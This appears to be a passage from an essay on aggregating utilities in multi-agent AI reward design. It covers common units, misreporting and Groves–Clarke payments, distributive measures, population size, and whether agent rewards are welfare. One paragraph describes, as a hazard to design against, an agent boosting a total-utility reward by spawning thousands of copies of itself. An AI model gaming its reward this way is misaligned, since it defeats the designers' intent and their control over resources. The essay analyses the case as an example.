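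They prove that a planner who compares utilities in a common unit, and otherwise accepts the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's theorem on social choice, has to maximise the sum of utilities. This is a strong argument for adding. But they don't claim that a coin brings everyone the same happiness, and a group may have no common unit, or several possible ones that can lead to different rankings of the same outcomes.

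The choice of unit for utility can change which policy looks better. In one example, a planner chooses between two tax changes that raise the same revenue from three households. In a common unit of utility, the households lose a total of 0.65 under the first change and 0.88 under the second, so the first is better. Economists often measure utility in money at fixed reference prices instead. By that measure, the losses are 1.55 and 1.31, so the second change looks better, although these money measures have no common unit of utility.

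### When exaggeration pays

Even after choosing a unit, a designer may depend on the agents' owners to report their payoffs. Suppose two firms' agents play the original Prisoner's Dilemma and maximise the sum of the payoffs the firms report. If the row player's owner multiplies its reports by 10, the agents choose the outcome in which the row player exploits the column player, and that owner's actual payoff rises from 3 points to 4. The other owner can respond by multiplying its own reports by 30. Each firm wants a factor more than twice the other's, so no pair of factors would satisfy both.

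Normalising puts an end to this particular race. As *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) notes, it prevents an agent from overshadowing the others by reporting extremely high utilities. It doesn't prevent lies about the values in between. Suppose two firms have to share one of three delivery schedules, and both use a scale from 0 to 10:

| Schedule | First firm | Second firm | Total |
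|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Honest reports lead to schedule B. If the first firm claims that B is worth 0 to it, the reported total for B falls to 10 and schedule A wins. The first firm gains 2 and the second loses 5. Normalising by range doesn't correct for the lie, because the false report has the same range as the true one. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that no normalisation that always leads to an outcome nobody could improve on without harming someone else is immune to lying, unless it always gives one party the outcome it prefers.

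The economist Theodore Groves found a way to make honesty pay by adding money. His mechanism has three steps:

1. Each agent reports what every option is worth to it.
2. The organiser picks the option with the highest reported total.
3. The organiser pays each agent the sum of the other agents' reported values for that option, plus an amount that doesn't depend on the agent's own report.

Write v_i(a) for the true value of option a to agent i, and v̂_j(a) for the value agent j reports. If the organiser picks a, agent i ends up with

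v_i(a) + Σ_{j≠i} v̂_j(a) + h_i

where h_i is the amount its report can't affect. Agent i therefore wants the option with the highest sum of its own true value and the others' reported values. If it reports honestly, the organiser picks exactly that option. A lie can only lead to the same option or a worse one for agent i, even if the other agents are lying.

In the example, with h_i set to 0, the first firm gets 8 + 10 = 18 by telling the truth and 10 + 5 = 15 by lying. Each firm now does best when the total is highest, as it would under the utilitarian reward. But the firms can keep their selfish agents, which removes the main objection to asking competing owners to adopt that reward.

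One limit is the cost. The organiser has paid out 18 to secure a schedule worth 18, and with n firms the bill is n − 1 times the total. Edward Clarke's version avoids this by charging each agent for the loss its presence causes the others. Without the first firm, the second would still have chosen schedule B, so the first firm pays nothing. Without the second firm, the first would have had A, worth 10 to it, instead of B, worth 8, so the second firm pays 2. After paying, each firm keeps the amount it adds to the total, much like a difference reward.

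The organiser can't give those 2 units to the first firm, because that firm would then have reason to claim that A is worth 12. B would still win, and the second firm's charge would rise to 4. In general, no choice of h_i makes the payments always cancel out, so some money has to come from outside or leave the group.

Collusion is harder to deal with. Suppose a project is worth 10 to each of two firms and costs a third firm 50. Honest reports would stop it. If both supporters claim it is worth 100, it goes ahead, and under Clarke's version neither pays anything, because the other's false report alone would have been enough. An owner who can enter two copies of the same program can do this alone.

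The mechanism also does not settle how to put different agents' utilities on a common scale. Its reports are in money, so they measure what an agent's owner would pay, and a rich owner may pay more for a small convenience than a poor one could pay for something vital.

### Equal and unequal totals

Even when reports are honest and on a common scale, some people may reject the total because it ignores how utility is distributed. Bailey calls this distributive indifference and illustrates it with two people, Lucky, whose life is good, and Unlucky, whose life is poor. A utilitarian prefers a large gain for Lucky to a small gain for Unlucky, because only the size of the gain matters. For the same reason, payoffs of 5 and 5 are as good as 10 and 0.

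Other ways of combining payoffs distinguish between them. The minimum counts only the worse-off agent, the product multiplies the payoffs together, and a concave sum adds up some function of them that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. The product is also known as Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash, and for two agents it gives the same ranking as the geometric mean of Zhu and colleagues. Suppose a designer can choose any of these five outcomes:

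| Payoffs | Sum | Minimum | Product | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 10 | **5** | 25 | 4.47 |
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |
| 9 and 3 | 12 | 3 | **27** | 4.73 |
| 16 and 1 | 17 | 1 | 16 | **5.00** |
| 20 and 0 | **20** | 0 | 0 | 4.47 |

Each column has a different winner. Moving from 5 and 5 to 9 and 3 gives one agent 4 more points and the other 2 fewer. This is an improvement by every measure except the minimum, which would still fall from 5 to 3 if the first agent gained 4,000 points.

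Some of these alternatives are still sensitive to scale. When the row player's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma are multiplied by 10, the sum of square roots is 7.32 if the row player exploits the column player and 7.21 if both cooperate, so it still favours the player with the larger payoffs. The minimum favours the column player instead. It is highest, at 4, when the row player cooperates and the column player defects, because the row player's inflated payoffs make it look well off even when it is exploited. Only the product still favours mutual cooperation, at 90 against 40 for every other outcome.

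Unlike the sum, the product of the agents' payoffs depends on whether the designer calculates it round by round or from average payoffs. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, where exploitation gives one agent 10 and the other 0, two agents can take turns defecting and average 5 each. The product of their averages is then 25, compared with 3 × 3 = 9 for steady cooperation. But the product in any single round of turn-taking is 0, so a reward that multiplies payoffs round by round would train the agents not to take turns, even though both would get more by doing so. To avoid this, the designer has to base the reward on running averages. That violates the independence condition of expected utility theory, because a coin toss between two outcomes that each have a product of 0 can then have a product of 25.

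According to Caradonna and Raines, the product is also a kind of sum, because maximising it is the same as maximising the sum of the payoffs' logarithms. These logarithms can also have a common unit, a proportional increase, so going from 1 to 2 counts as much as going from 10 to 20. They show that, for people who rank lotteries by expected utility and whose preferences are varied enough, every set of comparable utilities leads to a weighted sum, the product or a combination of the two. So a dispute over whether to maximise the sum or the product can be a dispute about units.

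An older utilitarian reply is that people who complain about distribution are confusing utility with the things that produce it. An extra loaf of bread does more for a hungry person than for someone with a full larder. If each person's utility is the square root of their number of loaves, total utility is highest when the loaves are split equally. The same reasoning supports moving money from rich to poor, at least until higher taxes discourage work. On this view, anyone shocked by the claim that utilities of 10 and 0 are as good as 5 and 5 is probably thinking of loaves or money.

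This works only if people benefit from bread in roughly similar ways. If one person gets ten times as much utility from any given amount, total utility is highest when that person gets 9.9 of the ten loaves, so diminishing returns do little to limit what a utility monster receives. The reply also doesn't help when Lucky really gains more than Unlucky, in which case a utilitarian has to accept the verdict.

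A program in a payoff table has no needs that points gradually satisfy, so its fourth point adds as much to the total as its first unless the designer makes later points count for less, for example by adding up the square roots of the agents' points. Whether square roots are appropriate depends on what the points measure. If they are money, taking the root roughly estimates utility, and a utilitarian can approve. If they already measure utility, taking the root gives extra weight to whoever has less, which departs from utilitarianism.

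### The pair, the system and everyone else

The total also depends on whose utility it includes. In 2024, Tennant and colleagues studied a population of 16 agents, but each utilitarian agent's reward covered only the two players in the current game. An agent with this reward has little reason to reform a defector it will never meet again. Retaliating immediately lowers the pair's total, and the benefit goes to the defector's later partners, whose utility the reward doesn't include.

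Counting all 16 agents would fix that but still leave out people who aren't players. Suppose two delivery robots each save 5 seconds by cutting across a pavement, together delaying a pedestrian by 30 seconds. The robots save 10 seconds in total, but the three together lose 20. However, each new member added to the sum makes the shared reward noisier, and somebody has to estimate the pedestrian's loss because the pedestrian doesn't report it.

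The number of agents can also change while they are running. The total and the average rank outcomes the same way when the number is fixed, but can rank them differently when it changes. If ten agents get 5 points each and the designer adds ten more that get 3 each, the total rises from 50 to 80 and the average falls from 5 to 4. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives a starker case, in which a population could become four times as large but its average well-being would halve. Total utilitarians think this change is obligatory, while average utilitarians think it is wrong.

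Software makes such cases easy to produce because copying a program takes few resources. An agent rewarded with the total could raise its reward by starting 2,000 copies of itself that get 0.1 points each, which adds 200 points. Shulman and Bostrom expect that artificial minds could quickly outnumber people in this way, and treat this as one route to super-beneficiaries. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this conflates one being that outweighs everyone with a crowd that does so collectively. The distinction matters because maximising the average instead of the total guards against the 2,000 copies but not against a single utility monster, whose enormous payoff raises both.

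Removing agents with below-average utility can raise the average. In the group of 20, switching off the ten agents that get 3 points would raise it from 4 back to 5. Nozick gave the extreme example of someone who would be so ecstatic at killing everyone else that the average would rise. The average also depends on how the designer counts programs. If two agents get 6 points each and one splits into two processes with 3 points each, the average falls from 6 to 4 although nobody has lost anything.

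The total avoids that problem but depends on where zero is set. Subtracting 4 from every payoff doesn't change how outcomes rank for a fixed group. But the ten extra agents would then get −1 each instead of 3, and adding them would lower the total from 10 to 0. A designer who lets agents create other agents therefore has to decide at what payoff an extra agent adds nothing to the total. The payoff tables in these experiments were not designed to set that level.

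### Is an agent's reward its welfare?

All this assumes that a program's points are worth counting. A utilitarian agent that cooperates with a defector in the 2023 Prisoner's Dilemma gets a payoff of 1 and a reward of 5, and it isn't obvious that either number measures how well off the agent is.

The case that an agent can have welfare starts from preferences. Shulman and Bostrom describe a functional account on which preferences are part of a convenient explanation of how a goal-directed system behaves. If an agent reliably steers towards coins, and the simplest explanation is that it wants them, it has a preference for coins. We can say this without settling whether the agent is conscious. If welfare consists in satisfied preferences, getting the coins is good for the agent. On this account, the reward matters because it shaped what the agent now pursues.

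That is weaker than saying that reward is welfare, and the stronger claim has odd results. A trained agent can keep acting the same way after its rewards stop, yet its welfare would vanish when training ended. Adding 100 to every reward in an endless game would make the agent far better off without changing its best choices. And if a utilitarian agent's reward were its welfare, exploitation by a selfish agent would not lower the pair's total welfare. Their rewards would be 5 and 4 under exploitation and 6 and 3 under mutual cooperation, which both add up to 9.

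The utilities added up also have to be something other than the rewards that the sum defines. Suppose each of two agents counted the other's reward as the other's welfare, so that r_1 = u_1 + r_2 and r_2 = u_2 + r_1. Substituting one equation into the other gives u_1 + u_2 = 0, so no such rewards exist in a game where the total u_1 + u_2 is positive.

Many philosophers would also require more before counting a preference. Some views count only preferences that the subject endorses on reflection, or those that come with dispositions such as feeling stress or joy. Hedonists count only experience, so on their view an agent without consciousness has no welfare. Shulman and Bostrom think that future digital minds could probably meet the extra conditions on preferences. A Q-learner with eight numbers in a table clearly doesn't, and their complaint about the thermostat suggests that they wouldn't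 want such a learner to count for as much as a person. The two sides therefore disagree less about the agents in these experiments than about what more sophisticated systems would need in order to count.

If the agents have no welfare, a high total is good only if the points stand for benefits to someone else. This follows from Bailey's definition of utilitarianism, under which one state of the world can be better than another only if it is better for at least one person. The total then adds up the utilities of owners, customers and bystanders, and a firm that runs nine agents counts as one owner. Grouping the agents' payoffs by owner leaves the total unchanged but can change the average, the minimum and the product.
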